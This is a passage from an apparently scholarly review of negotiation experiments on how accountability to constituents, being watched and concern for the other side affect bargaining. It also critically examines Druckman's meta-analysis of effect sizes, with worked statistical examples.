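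Benton and Druckman's 1974 experiment, in which all the representatives were women, makes this explanation less convincing. If women generally assumed that constituents wanted them to be accommodating, those without instructions should have bargained more softly than they did. But the two experiments are hard to compare because Benton and Druckman's constituents controlled the representatives' rewards, which could matter more than any belief about how women should behave. The students of 1986 may also have had ideas about men and women that later students would not share.

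### Seeing the opponent

*Looking and Competing* (Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, 1981) varied accountability to constituents and what its subtitle calls visual access, meaning whether the two negotiators could see each other. Some accounts of this research nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence about surveillance. Druckman describes visual access as teammates' access to the negotiation, and Putnam and colleagues also treat it as observation by constituents.

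The misreading matters because it would make the experiment the missing evidence that being watched by constituents makes negotiators tougher, even when no one judges them afterward. According to Putnam and colleagues, negotiators with visual access used more pressure tactics, including threats and arguments, and made more efforts to raise their own status. Cooperation declined even when constituents did not hold their representatives accountable for the settlement. Because the opponents were the ones who could see each other, the result suggests instead that face-to-face contact can encourage competition. Opponents can try to stare each other down, for example, which is impossible through a partition.

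Druckman gives three effects for yielding, from .26 to .29, which are not small. His statistics fit an experiment with 64 pairs, 16 in each combination of accountability and visual access. But these effects bear on whether negotiators should meet in person or talk by telephone. Druckman counted them under visibility, so his average for that category partly reflects something other than an audience.

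### An audience that gives feedback

Carnevale and Pruitt's experiments leave open whether representatives care about being seen or about what the people watching will think of them. Druckman and Rozelle (1975), in *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*, had come close to addressing this question four years before *Looking Tough*. They told 196 psychology students at the University of Houston to expect a debate on a religious topic. For some the topic was whether Jesus was born of a virgin, and for others it was whether abstinence and the rhythm method were the only acceptable forms of birth control.

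Each student first marked a position on an eight-point scale, from certain that the statement was true to certain that it was false. The experimenter then assigned the student to defend the opposite end of the scale, supposedly at random. Students who felt unable to defend that position could choose another, including their own, but they were told in the instructions that this might reduce their chances of winning. They therefore had to choose between defending what they believed and keeping a competitive advantage.

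Half the students expected to debate in private, report the outcome and have it evaluated. The other half expected observers to evaluate both their performance and the outcome, and to give them feedback at the end. Some students in each half believed they represented a team whose members would judge them. The others represented only themselves, and the experimenter would judge them.

Druckman and Rozelle measured how far each student agreed to move toward the assigned position, as a share of the distance. A student who had marked 2, received 8 and agreed to defend 5 would score .50. Students who expected observers averaged .63, and those who expected privacy averaged .49. Most students made an all-or-nothing choice:

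| Choice | Private debate, outcome judged | Observed debate, outcome and performance judged |
|---|---|---|
| Took the assigned position | 44% | 55% |
| Kept their own position | 43% | 27% |

The difference in scores was statistically significant but small (r = .16), and the expected audience accounted for about 2.6% of the variation. This difference did not depend on whether the student represented a team, and representing a team had no significant effect of its own.

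The students who expected observers gave up more of what they believed so that they could concede less of their competitive position. A union negotiator would do something similar if she privately thought 4% was fair but agreed to argue for 6% because the members would be listening. The result is easy to misread because "compromise" can refer to either beliefs or competitive position. Druckman and Rozelle wrote that these students compromised more, while Druckman, summarizing the experiment 18 years later, wrote that they compromised less.

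Her willingness to argue for 6% would not show how far she'd come down once management refused. The students' choices don't show how much they would have conceded either, because no debate took place. After they had made their choices, the experimenter asked who had been selected as the team's spokesman, and everyone raised a hand. Druckman and Rozelle acknowledged that the next step was to study actual negotiations.

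They nevertheless drew the bold conclusion that the loyalty Blake and Mouton saw in group representatives may arise mainly because representatives expect constituents to evaluate their performance. The absence of a representation effect supports this conclusion. So does the finding that observers made as much difference to students who faced the experimenter as to those who faced teammates, since the experimenter had no side in the debate to be loyal to.

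But they overstated how well they had isolated evaluation. They called it the only essential difference between the two halves, although the students who expected to be evaluated also expected an audience and feedback, and any of the three could have produced the result. The private debaters expected evaluation too, so the experiment cannot show what happens when nobody judges the outcome.

Druckman and Rozelle also tried to find out what the students had been thinking, with little success. Students who expected observers were more likely to see the debate as a win-lose contest. The difference was larger among those who represented only themselves, perhaps because team representatives already saw it that way when they expected privacy. But seeing the debate as a contest was barely related to the position a student chose (r = -.16, not statistically significant). So the audience probably did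 not influence students' positions mainly by making the debate feel like a contest.

### Looking tough and having something to show

Being watched and being judged later might have different effects because constituents see different things in each case. Members who watch the wage talks see how their negotiator behaves. A threat to strike looks like loyalty. Asking whether management cares more about pay or scheduling is the first step toward the better trade, but it may look like an invitation to make a deal at the members' expense. The members also see each concession as she makes it, before they know what she'll get in return.

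Members who hear only the result on Sunday can't reward a threat they never heard. Their negotiator needs a result she can defend, but she can reach it however she likes. On Thursday she can suggest giving up all four steps on notice, then withdraw the suggestion if management offers too little for it. But she may still refuse to go below 4%, or choose an even split because it is easier to explain than the trade. Being judged later can make her stubborn about the final terms, but it gives her less reason to be aggressive during the talks.

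If this explanation is right, being watched should mainly make representatives use more contentious tactics and exchange less information, while being judged later should mainly affect the terms they are willing to accept. The 1979 experiment fits the prediction about watching, since tactics became more contentious and joint outcomes fell. It doesn't test the difference between watching and later judgment, which would require researchers to vary the two separately and record both tactics and final terms.

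Being watched could also make a representative more flexible. Members who have seen management refuse to move for six hours need no further proof that 4% was the best offer available, whereas a negotiator who bargained in private has to persuade them, perhaps by prolonging the talks. The experiments suggest that the wish to look tough usually outweighs this effect, at least among male students in a short negotiation. Over months of talks, members might learn to tell useful threats from ones made for show.

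### Where each study belongs

The table below sorts the main experiments into the four situations. An experiment appears more than once if its participants faced different situations. Constituents count as judges if they would presumably learn the result, even if nobody asked them for a formal verdict.

| | No judgment afterward | Judgment afterward |
|---|---|---|
| **Not watched** | Druckman, 1967; Benton, 1972 (unaccountable representatives); Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, 1981 (low accountability) | Benton, 1972 (accountable representatives); Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer, 1981 (high accountability); Druckman and Rozelle (private debate); Organ, 1971, Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979, and Pruitt and colleagues, 1986 (unwatched representatives) |
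| **Watched** | No negotiation experiment | Druckman and Rozelle (observed debate); Organ, 1971, Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton, 1979, and Pruitt and colleagues, 1986 (watched representatives) |

None of these experiments separates the effect of being watched from the effect of being judged. Organ's experiment and those of 1979 and 1986 show what watching adds when the watchers are the representative's own constituents, who can form an opinion of her whether or not they watch. Watching might have much less effect if the watchers could not judge her.

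Even the evidence about watched and judged representatives is more limited than the list suggests, because Druckman and Rozelle's students never debated. Some studies of representation may also contain evidence of this kind. In Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister's 1972 study of how children divided resources, the representatives' teammates were present during the bargaining. Druckman reports an r of .53 for one comparison with children who represented only themselves, which is one of the largest representation effects in his review. He suspected that the teammates' presence contributed to it.

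The closest evidence on being watched without being judged comes from outside negotiation. In Bert Brown's 1970 experiments on saving face, as Druckman and Rozelle describe them, people who had performed an embarrassing task could earn a large payment by describing their feelings to a panel and demonstrating how they had performed it, or a small payment by writing an anonymous description instead. They gave up more money to avoid the panel when it was going to evaluate them than when it was not. Druckman later described this as a comparison between having an audience and having none, but in his own table he lists it as one between evaluative and nonevaluative audiences. The effects were fairly large (.45 and .33).

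Brown's result suggests that people mind an audience more when it judges them. An audience that doesn't judge may still have an effect, since Brown's participants may have been willing to pay something to avoid any panel. Embarrassment may also work differently from the pressure on a negotiator, who can't escape that pressure by walking out.

The empty place in the table would be hard to fill completely, because nobody can stop constituents from forming opinions about what they see. An experimenter could make those opinions harmless by having the constituents watch one of several representatives through a video link that disguised her face and voice, never telling them who she was and giving them no say over her pay. If she bargained harder than an unwatched representative who also did not have to explain her decisions, fear of blame would be an unlikely reason. The sight of an audience might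 instead remind her whom she was bargaining for.

Such an experiment would also need many participants to show whether judgment changes the effect of watching. The researcher would have to subtract one difference from another, and with equal numbers in all four situations, the result has twice the chance error of a simple comparison between watched and unwatched pairs. Detecting a change as large as the effect of watching itself, with the same reliability, would therefore take four times as many pairs, or 256 if 64 were enough to study watching.

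## Accountability and agreements that benefit both sides, 1978 to 2000

A representative who expects her constituents to judge the deal may refuse to go below certain terms. In a distributive negotiation, her refusal can only win her a larger share or cause a deadlock. In an integrative one, it might also lead her to reject a poor compromise and look for a trade. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt published two papers related to this possibility in 1984. In one, accountability raised the joint outcome under one condition and lowered it under another. They had predicted something like this from dual-concern theory.

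### Two concerns and four strategies

Dual-concern theory explains a negotiator's strategy by how much she cares about her own side's outcome and how much she cares about the other side's. Shearman (2004), in *A Test of the Dual Concern Theory and Power Differential Effect*, traces the theory to a 1964 scheme by Blake and Mouton, who had sorted managers by their concern for production and their concern for people. Pruitt (1983), in *Strategic Choice in Negotiation*, used the two concerns to explain how negotiators choose among four strategies:

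| | Weak concern for the other side's outcome | Strong concern for the other side's outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong concern for one's own outcome** | Contending | Problem solving |
| **Weak concern for one's own outcome** | Inaction | Yielding |

A contending negotiator tries to force her will on the other side, while a yielding one lowers her own goals. Problem solving means looking for an agreement both sides can accept, and inaction means doing as little as possible.

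Some researchers add compromise as a fifth strategy and put it in the middle of the table. Shearman reports that Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin thought this unnecessary. In their 1986 book on the theory, they treated compromise as the result of both sides yielding, or of both trying to solve the problem and giving up too early.

The two concerns can vary independently. A union negotiator can badly want a 6% rise and also want the company to do well, perhaps because her members' jobs depend on it. Shearman cites two studies in which the correlation between the concerns was close to zero.

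Pruitt also thought that negotiators consider whether a strategy is feasible and what drawbacks it would have. Many negotiators have a fixed-pie perception, the belief that the other side's interests are directly opposed to their own on every issue. They may therefore see no point in looking for a trade, even if they care about both sides.

In the theory, accountability makes negotiators resist yielding, which means they are unwilling to go below their goals whatever their attitude to the other side. Shearman notes that researchers have also produced this resistance by giving negotiators a high minimum or relaxing the time pressure on them. To make negotiators care more about the other side, researchers have told them to cooperate, put them in a good mood or led them to expect to meet the other negotiator again.

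### Why the wage talks need both

The wage talks have 25 possible packages, since there are five pay rises and five periods of notice. Suppose each negotiator privately decides on the lowest number of points she will accept, and both choose the same number. The higher they set it, the fewer packages they can agree on:

| Lowest score each side will accept | Packages acceptable to both | Joint outcome |
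|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 | 80 to 160 |
| 60 | 5 | 120 to 160 |
| 70 | 2 | 140 or 160 |
| 80 | 1 | 160 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 (deadlock) |

Two negotiators who will each accept 60 points can stop as soon as they reach the even split, 4% and six days' notice. Even if they get along well, they may miss the trade that would give both of them more, because neither needs a better deal. If both insist on 80 points, the even split is unacceptable and the only package that works is 6% with two days' notice. If both insist on 90, they will deadlock however well they understand each other.

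High minimums rule out poor agreements, but the negotiators still don't know which agreement is good for both sides, because neither can see the other's points. The union's negotiator can reach 80 points in three ways: 4% with ten days, which leaves management 20 points; 5% with six days, which leaves it 50; or 6% with two days, which leaves it 80. If she doesn't care how management does, she has no reason to prefer the third, and she may threaten a strike to get one of the others. If management's negotiator is just as firm and indifferent, the talks can end in deadlock even though a package that satisfies both was available.

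A negotiator who cares about both sides' outcomes has a reason to ask which issue matters more to management. She insists on her 80 points but is flexible about how she gets them. The theory therefore predicts the best joint outcomes when both negotiators resist yielding and also care about the other side.

Firmness on both sides matters. If management would settle for 40 points, it might accept 5% and six days as soon as the union proposed them, and the joint outcome would be 130.

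A negotiator may still need to yield, since even in the trade the union gives up 40 points of its opening demand. Pruitt thought that some yielding by both sides could make problem solving easier. Contending could also help by giving each side realistic expectations, as long as both could still change course.

### Integrative tasks in which accountability did harm

By 1984 there was already evidence that accountability could lower joint outcomes. In a 1978 experiment on integrative bargaining, Pruitt and colleagues found that accountable negotiators reached agreements worth less to the two sides together. The experiment's title also mentions surveillance, so it may help fill the gap in the evidence about being watched without being judged. A year later, *Looking Tough* reported that representatives under surveillance were contentious and reached low joint outcomes.

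In a 1984 experiment by Margaret Neale, an arbitrator would decide the outcome if negotiators failed to agree. Neale drew some negotiators' attention to the costs of arbitration and others' attention to the costs of a negotiated settlement, such as displeasing constituents by conceding. The second group was less likely to settle.

Neale's result supports the idea that representatives hold out because they fear their constituents' reaction. The evidence about accountability is indirect, however, because the result concerns which drawbacks negotiators noticed. A union negotiator always has to face the members, but she may sometimes be thinking more about the arbitrator. The result also suggests that the same negotiator could become more willing to settle if reminded that the members would blame her for a bad award.

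Later work also found the competitive response. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, replicated it among people who negotiated alone.

### The two-edged sword

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt suspected that these results depended on something the experiments had in common. Participants usually met as strangers, negotiated once and left, which gave them little reason to care how the other side did. In *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* (1984), Ben-Yoav and Pruitt therefore varied two things in an integrative task. They made some negotiators highly accountable to constituents and others less so, and they led some to expect that they would cooperate with the other negotiator afterward. Crossing the two gave four situations. In the table, each result is relative to the other result in the same row:

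| | Low accountability | High accountability |
|---|---|---|
| **No future cooperation expected** | Less contentious behavior, higher joint outcomes | More contentious behavior, lower joint outcomes |
| **Future cooperation expected** | Lower joint outcomes | Higher joint outcomes |

The first row repeats the earlier findings. Accountable negotiators who did not expect to cooperate later used contentious tactics and reached worse joint outcomes. Accountability improved joint outcomes among negotiators who did expect to cooperate.

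Dual-concern theory explains the reversal by assuming that accountability made negotiators hold to their goals in both rows. Those without concern for the other side pursued their goals by contending, while those with such concern could neither give in nor fight comfortably, so they had to look for an agreement that was good for both. Unaccountable negotiators who expected to cooperate had less reason to hold out and could keep the relationship pleasant by accepting something like the even split.

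Druckman offers a different explanation. His review includes a 1984 result from Ben-Yoav and Pruitt in which representatives bargained less competitively than nonrepresentatives. He attributes this result to a cooperative orientation that led the representatives to yield to reach a settlement. Leaving the result out raises his average effect of representation on yielding from .24 to .30.

If Druckman were right, the representatives would have become softer, and accountability would not have made them resist at all. But his category of yielding covers perceptions and stated intentions as well as moves and outcomes, so a negotiator who makes fewer threats could count as more yielding even if she keeps her goals. His explanation also does not easily account for the high joint outcomes. In the wage talks, two negotiators who only give way are likely to end near the middle, with a combined 120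 points. To reach 160, they need a reason to keep looking for a better agreement.

The approval reading suggests a third explanation, which is that representatives who expect to cooperate with the other side later may assume that their constituents want good relations too. Accountability would then make them more cooperative for the same reason it made Benton and Druckman's representatives more cooperative when their constituents asked for cooperation. In that case, constituents would lead representatives to care about the other side as well as to resist yielding.

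A researcher could separate these explanations by asking representatives before the talks what lowest result they would accept and what they thought their constituents wanted. If accountability raised a union negotiator's minimum from 50 points to 70 while she still believed the members wanted to beat management, dual-concern theory would better explain her success at finding trades. If her minimum stayed at 50 but she had come to believe that the members wanted cooperation, the approval explanation would be better.

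Besides making negotiators care about each other, expecting to cooperate later may give each of them something to lose from a threat and let them return a concession another day. De Dreu (2014) wrote that integrative agreements are easier to reach when negotiators take a long-term view, and advised institutions to promote "benign, low-pressure environments." The advice about low pressure is hard to reconcile with the 1984 result, in which pressure from constituents improved the agreement for negotiators who expected to cooperate.

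In the experiment, negotiators in the table's second row expected future cooperation. Real negotiators often meet again too, but they may not expect to cooperate. A union officer who expects another fight with the same manager next spring has good reason to build a reputation for toughness now.

### Firmness without constituents

The companion paper, *Resistance to Yielding and the Expectation of Cooperative Future Interaction in Negotiation* (Ben-Yoav and Pruitt, 1984), varied resistance to yielding itself, along with the same expectation of future cooperation. Negotiators who expected to cooperate achieved high joint outcomes when they also resisted yielding, but tended to reach agreements worth less when their resistance was low.

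This is the pattern we would expect from the table of minimums. It strengthens the dual-concern explanation of the two-edged sword, because the same reversal appeared when the researchers produced firmness in another way. The two papers' results fit together if accountability works by making people firm, but the companion paper cannot show that it does. Accountability could produce the same reversal through a different mechanism.

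A negotiator given a high goal, such as at least 70 points, can stop worrying once she reaches it, but an accountable representative with 70 points still has to face members who may dislike how she got them. Accountability could therefore make a negotiator firm about the total and also discourage the particular concessions that a good trade requires.

### A review of 28 studies

The broadest evidence for dual-concern theory comes from *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), a statistical review of 28 studies. The review compared prosocial negotiators, who cared about both sides' outcomes, with egoistic negotiators, who cared only about their own. It also sorted the studies by whether resistance to yielding was high, low or unknown.

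This allowed them to compare dual-concern theory with Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition. According to Deutsch, negotiators with a cooperative orientation communicate honestly and treat a conflict as a shared problem, while competitive ones become suspicious and try to win. If Deutsch's theory were the whole explanation, a prosocial motive should improve negotiations whether or not people resisted yielding.

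De Dreu and colleagues found that prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes, but only when resistance to yielding was high or unknown. Two prosocial negotiators with low resistance will settle for very little, so they can agree on the first decent package, which in the wage talks is probably not the best one.

The studies with unknown resistance are harder to interpret. If their negotiators had fairly high goals, the result fits the theory well. But some may have had low goals, and the theory predicts no benefit for them. Only the studies that set or measured resistance can show that the benefit depends on it.

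The results also depended on how studies treated pairs that failed to agree, a choice that could make firmness or accountability seem helpful or harmful. Suppose ten pairs of firm union and management negotiators face the table of points, and six find the trade while four deadlock. If a researcher leaves out the deadlocks, the average joint outcome is 160, above the 120 that ten yielding pairs would get from splitting every issue. If the researcher counts each deadlock as zero, the firm pairs average 96, which is worse than the yielding pairs.

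De Dreu and colleagues also found that the results varied with how researchers had recruited participants and with whether the study had been published.

### How well the theory has held up

Three other tests, which looked more closely at individual negotiators, were less favorable. *A Test of the Motivations Underlying Choice of Conflict Strategies* (1999) examined people's reasons for choosing a strategy. Concern for oneself and concern for the other side were related to dominating and obliging, which are close to contending and yielding. But the two concerns did not combine as the theory predicts to explain integrating, compromising or avoiding. Integrating is the paper's term for problem solving, the strategy through which accountability is supposed to do some good. However, people may think about strategies differently from how they negotiate, and the table of minimums shows that firmness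 could raise joint outcomes even if nobody consciously chose to solve problems.

Rhoades and Carnevale (1999), in *The Behavioral Context of Strategic Choice in Negotiation*, gave undergraduates conflict scenarios that varied the negotiator's concern for each side's outcomes and the other party's behavior. The theory's predictions held when the opponent behaved as the negotiator's own motives would have led her to behave. A firm but cooperative union negotiator might therefore look for trades with a manager who does the same, and give up on them with a manager who makes threats. This limits what an accountable negotiator can achieve alone. In the two-edged sword experiment, a negotiator who expected to cooperate probably faced someone who did too.

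Shearman ran a large role-play with 356 participants, who could reach the best agreement only by exchanging information. Her results gave partial support at best to the earlier findings for the theory, whether she used the concerns she had tried to create or those the participants reported. Only about 12% of the pairs reached the integrative agreement. Pairs that exchanged more information were more likely to find it, and Shearman suggested that a fixed-pie perception kept many of the others from doing so. If so, neither concern will help much until negotiators realize they have something to trade.

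Little of this evidence is directly about accountability. The 1978 experiment varied accountability, and the 1984 companion paper varied resistance to yielding. Of these studies, only the two-edged sword experiment varied both accountability and concern for the other side, which is necessary to test the theory's account of representatives. The 28 studies support the general claim that cooperation leads to better outcomes when people are also firm, but they do not establish that having people answer to constituents is a good way to make them firm.

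A 1993 experiment by Kramer, Pommerenke and Newton dealt with accountability between the negotiators, which its designers expected to strengthen a preference for equal outcomes. Shearman, however, gives it as an example of using accountability to constituents to increase concern for oneself. The two kinds of accountability put a union negotiator under very different pressures, since in one she has to justify herself to the manager across the table and in the other to the union's members.

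The reversal is plausible and has some support from later experiments in which dovish constituents improved joint outcomes in integrative tasks. But its size and reliability are much less certain than the finding that prosocial negotiators do better when they resist yielding.

Caution, as well as concern for the other side, may help accountable negotiators do well together. *When vigilance prevails* (Peng, Dunn and Conlon, 2015) compared pairs who concentrated on avoiding losses and meeting their obligations with pairs who concentrated on making gains. In two studies in which a supervisor expected high performance and would evaluate it, the cautious pairs reached better joint financial outcomes, although earlier research had favored negotiators who concentrated on gains. Perhaps cautious negotiators who have to answer for a result check more carefully whether they have missed something.

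## Druckman's meta-analysis and the size of the effect, 1993 to 1994

By 1990, experimenters had found that answering to constituents could make negotiators tougher, make little difference or even improve the deal. No single experiment could show how large the effect was on average, or whether accountability mattered more than a deadline or a stubborn opponent. Druckman addressed both questions in 1993 with a meta-analysis, which converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them.

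Druckman wanted to test Blake and Mouton's claim that group loyalty is the main cause of competitive bargaining. If they were right, he reasoned, representing a group should have a larger average effect than anything else experimenters had varied. He issued the analysis as a working paper in January 1993 and published a revised version in a journal in 1994. The two versions group the studies differently, so a figure from one doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

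### How he chose and grouped the studies

The working paper covers experiments published between 1966 and 1991, nearly all of them in refereed journals. Druckman sorted them by what the experimenters had varied, which gave him eight categories:

- whether negotiators represented a group or only themselves
- whether they had planned a strategy or studied the issues beforehand
- whether their orientation was competitive or cooperative
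- whether anyone watched
- whether the opponent was tough or soft
- how far apart the two sides started
- how important the issues were
- whether there was time pressure

Druckman looked at two outcomes, how far people yielded (70 comparisons) and how long they took to agree (26 comparisons). He did not pool deadlocks separately, so the meta-analysis has no figure for how much more often representatives fail to agree.

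An experiment qualified only if it compared two groups and reported suitable statistics. Druckman also stopped looking for studies in a category once more of them seemed unlikely to change whether the category's average effect was statistically significant. That is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists but a poor way to measure its size, because further studies could still change the average without changing its significance.

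### From test statistics to correlations

Most of the experiments reported an F ratio, which compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them. Druckman converted each F to a correlation, r, with the formula

r = √(F ÷ (F + df))

where df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of participants or pairs minus the number of groups. For Klimoski's 1972 experiment, F was 4.68 and df was 184, so r is the square root of 4.68 ÷ 188.68, or .16.

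The effect at the high end comes from the 1972 experiments by Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister, in which some children divided limited resources on behalf of a team and others did so for themselves. In one comparison F was 5.72 and df was 15, so r is the square root of 5.72 ÷ 20.72, or .53. This F ratio is similar to Klimoski's, but the r is more than three times as large.

Rozelle and Druckman's 1971 experiment shows the role of sample size even more clearly. Its F was also 5.72, but with 48 degrees of freedom r comes to .33. A large F means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference between groups. Chance can produce larger differences in a small sample, so the groups have to differ more to reach the same F.

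Small experiments give imprecise results. By the usual calculation, the children's .53 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about .07 to .80, and Klimoski's .16 with one from about .02 to .30. Because these ranges overlap, representing a team may not have affected the children more than evaluation affected Klimoski's bargainers.

Small experiments also need to find a larger effect to reach significance. With 15 degrees of freedom, r must be at least about .48 to be significant at the usual 5% level, but with 184 it need only be about .14. If journals prefer significant results, the small experiments they publish will tend to overestimate the effect.

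### Could the pooled results be chance?

Druckman tested whether a category of results might be due to chance by converting each result's probability to a z score, which is higher for less likely results. He then added the scores and divided the sum by the square root of the number of studies. Suppose four studies each have a z of 1.5. A score at least that high would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred, so no single study is convincing. Their combined Z is 6 ÷ 2, or 3, which would occur by chance only about once in 740 tries.

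He also calculated a fail-safe N, the number of additional studies it would take to make a combined result nonsignificant. The calculation assumes that the missing studies found, on average, nothing at all. At the 1% level that Druckman used, the formula is

fail-safe N = (sum of the z scores ÷ 2.33)² − number of studies

For the four imaginary studies, this gives about 2.6, so three unpublished studies with no effect would be enough to undo the result. Druckman reported that it would take over 50 such studies to undo the results for preparation, orientation and the distance between starting positions. Only the importance of the issues had no significant effect on yielding.

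Neither Z nor the fail-safe N is a good measure of the effect's size. Enough large studies with an r of .05 would make both high. The fail-safe N also overstates how many unpublished studies it would take to make the result nonsignificant if those studies found effects in the opposite direction.

### How much representation matters

In the 1993 working paper, representation has an average r of .24 for yielding. The table compares it with four other variables. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group expected to be tougher yields less than a randomly chosen member of the other group, assuming that the groups are equal in size and their results follow a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

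| What the experiments varied | Average r for yielding | Share of variation explained | Chance of yielding less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | .39 | 15% | 73% |
| Orientation | .39 | 15% | 73% |
| Visibility | .28 | 8% | 66% |
| Representation | .24 | 6% | 64% |
| Importance of the issues | .13 | 2% | 57% |

An r of .24 means that if we picked one representative and one person bargaining for herself at random, the representative would be the tougher of the two about 64 times in 100. Suppose that people bargaining over their own pay would accept a 4% rise on average, and about two thirds of them would accept between 3% and 5%. People bargaining over somebody else's pay would then hold out for about 4.5% on average. The extra half point is worth having, but knowing that a negotiator has constituents tells us little about how she in particular will bargain.

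Representation also lengthened negotiations, with an average r of .26. This was the weakest effect on time in the review, and the strongest was that of time pressure, at .43.

Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's 1984 experiment, in which representatives who expected to cooperate later were less competitive, has an r of -.46 and strongly affects these averages. Without it, the average for yielding rises to .30, which moves representation above visibility. Leaving out Hermann and Kogan's result for delegates and leaders, which has an r of -.10 for time, raises the average for time from .26 to .31.

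The 1984 result is negative, but that is not a good reason to leave it out. It may be the best evidence in the category that the effect depends on the situation. Still, removing that one experiment changes the average so much that the average is not a precise estimate. The 12 results for representation vary so widely that the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about .1 to .4. That range includes the .39 for preparation and orientation, so the order of the variables in the table is much less certain than it appears. Druckman acknowledged in a footnote that he had too few studies per category to test the differences between averages.

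### Constituents in the other categories

Druckman concluded that his results challenge Blake and Mouton, since several other variables affected yielding more than representation did. That conclusion depends heavily on how he classified constituents' influence. In Organ's study, superiors told representatives to compete, and Druckman counted the result (r = .66) under orientation. He did the same with Benton and Druckman's experiment on constituents who expected a win or cooperation. He counted the effect of constituents watching under visibility.

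Preparation also overlaps with representation. The tough bargainers in the preparation category had usually planned strategy with members of their own group, and Druckman noted that such groups tend to be more cohesive than groups that only study the issues. Blake and Mouton could fairly reply that group loyalty works through this kind of planning. A union negotiator who spends a week with the members planning how to get 6% is under their influence all week, even though a meta-analyst would classify the result as an effect of preparation.

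The analysis is stronger evidence against the simpler claim that representing a group is enough to make people tough. Experimenters often found larger effects when they added a message from constituents or a planning session with them than when they only gave someone a group to represent.

The overlap is less of a problem for visibility than it might seem. That category averages five experiments, one of which, *Looking and Competing*, varied whether the opponents could see each other. Without it, the average is .28. The average is also .28 for just the two experiments in which constituents watched actual negotiations, Organ's and the 1986 one on men and women. But that average is based on only two experiments, and in both the people watching could judge the representatives.

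### What changed in the published article

In the 1994 article, Druckman separated accountability from representation, which made nine categories. Orientation, preparation, time pressure and the distance between starting positions had the strongest effects. The opponent's concession strategy, representation and accountability had significantly weaker effects, and visibility and the importance of the issues had the weakest.

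The new category addresses a weakness of the working paper, which had averaged experiments on having constituents together with experiments on answering to them. According to the article's abstract, strong pressure on representatives to be accountable did not make the effects larger. This is a problem for the view that representatives are tough because they fear their constituents' judgment. If so, experiments that increased the fear should have produced more toughness than experiments that merely gave people a group to represent.

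The working paper's figures suggest something similar, though they can't replace the article's. Three of its representation results come from experiments that mainly varied accountability. They are .29 for Gruder (the average of two measures), .26 for Benton and .16 for Klimoski. Their mean is .24, the same as for the whole category. Adding the -.46 from a 1984 paper on accountability lowers the mean to .06. With so few experiments, the results can support almost any conclusion about whether accountability adds to the effect of representation.

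Visibility and the opponent's strategy both ranked lower in the 1994 article than in the 1993 working paper. Visibility moved from slightly ahead of representation to behind it. Such changes are a good reason to rely on the broad division into stronger and weaker influences rather than on the exact order.

### Small experiments and large effects

Druckman gave every experiment in a category the same weight, so the children's experiment with 15 degrees of freedom counted as much as Klimoski's with 184. Later meta-analysts usually give larger studies more weight because their results are more precise.

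Weighting the results by degrees of freedom lowers the average effect of representation considerably. The 11 positive results have a simple average of about .30 and a weighted average of about .24, and including the negative result would lower the weighted average further. The five experiments with the fewest degrees of freedom, from 15 to 44, average .39, while the other six, with 48 to 184, average about .25.

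| Experiment | Degrees of freedom | r for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister, 1972 | 15 | .53 |
| Hermann and Kogan, 1968 | 18 | .39 |
| Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister, 1972 (second comparison) | 20 | .44 |
| Druckman, 1967 | 112 | .05 |
| Klimoski, 1972 | 184 | .16 |

(The .44 follows from the F ratio in Druckman's main table. Elsewhere in the working paper he appears to give the same comparison as .39.)

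Selective publication would produce this pattern, since small experiments with weak effects would go unpublished. The pattern could also arise because researchers put small groups through more intense experiences. The children, for example, bargained with their teammates beside them. Eleven results are too few to tell these explanations apart. The fail-safe N doesn't help, because it wasn't designed to detect whether published effects are too large.

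A cautious reading is that the average effect of representation on yielding in these experiments is probably nearer .2 than .3.

### Conditions that marked the strongest effects

Averages hide the situations in which an effect is strong, so Druckman compared the procedures of the experiments with the largest and smallest effects in each category. For representation, he contrasted the children's experiments and Hermann and Kogan's with his own from 1967 and Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's. He concluded that representatives may compromise less when

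- their teammates are present during the bargaining
- they answer to superiors in a hierarchy
- no obvious compromise is available
- they approach the task competitively.

Each of these four conditions is plausible, and the experiments on constituents' messages support the last one. But the evidence that they are causes is weak. Druckman drew them from a few experiments that differed in many other ways, including the participants' ages. The three comparisons with strong effects were also the smallest of the 11 positive ones, and small experiments produce the most extreme results even when their procedures are ordinary. Druckman called the conditions hypotheses for further experiments.

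Druckman's comparison of extremes has another difficulty, which involves his summary of when bargainers stick to their positions. He wrote that they do so when they have prepared strategies in cohesive groups and face a deadline. Four items later, he wrote that they also do so when they have no time limit or a weak one.

The contradiction arises because r measures the difference between two groups. Druckman suspected that deadlines made people who had only studied the issues yield more. This would widen the difference between them and people who had planned a strategy, even if the planners became no tougher. Similarly, a large effect of representation could mean that representatives were unusually stubborn or that people bargaining for themselves were unusually easygoing. A union therefore can't predict from the effect size alone how its negotiator will behave.

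### What averages of main effects leave out

Druckman could include only main effects, meaning the difference a variable makes when averaged over the other conditions in an experiment. This is a serious limitation for accountability, because its effects seem to depend on the situation.

Suppose that accountability makes union negotiators give up 20 fewer points when they expect never to see the manager again, and 20 more when they expect to work with him afterward. In an experiment with equal numbers in both situations, the main effect of accountability would be zero. If three quarters of the negotiators expected never to see him again, accountability would reduce concessions by an average of 10 points, even though its effect in each situation was the same.

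The size of an average over many experiments depends partly on which situations researchers chose to study, and for a long time they mostly studied strangers who would bargain only once. If researchers had run ten experiments like the one in 1984, the average effect of representation might have been close to zero, even if negotiators had behaved the same way in each situation.

### Sixteen influences at once

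Druckman also wondered whether experiments that vary one or two things at a time underestimate the effect of many pressures acting together. He had run a simulation in 1991 to find out, and *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility* (Druckman, 1992) describes it in detail. The participants were 41 young scientists at an international research institute in Austria and 17 people, nearly all trainee diplomats, at Vienna's diplomatic academy.

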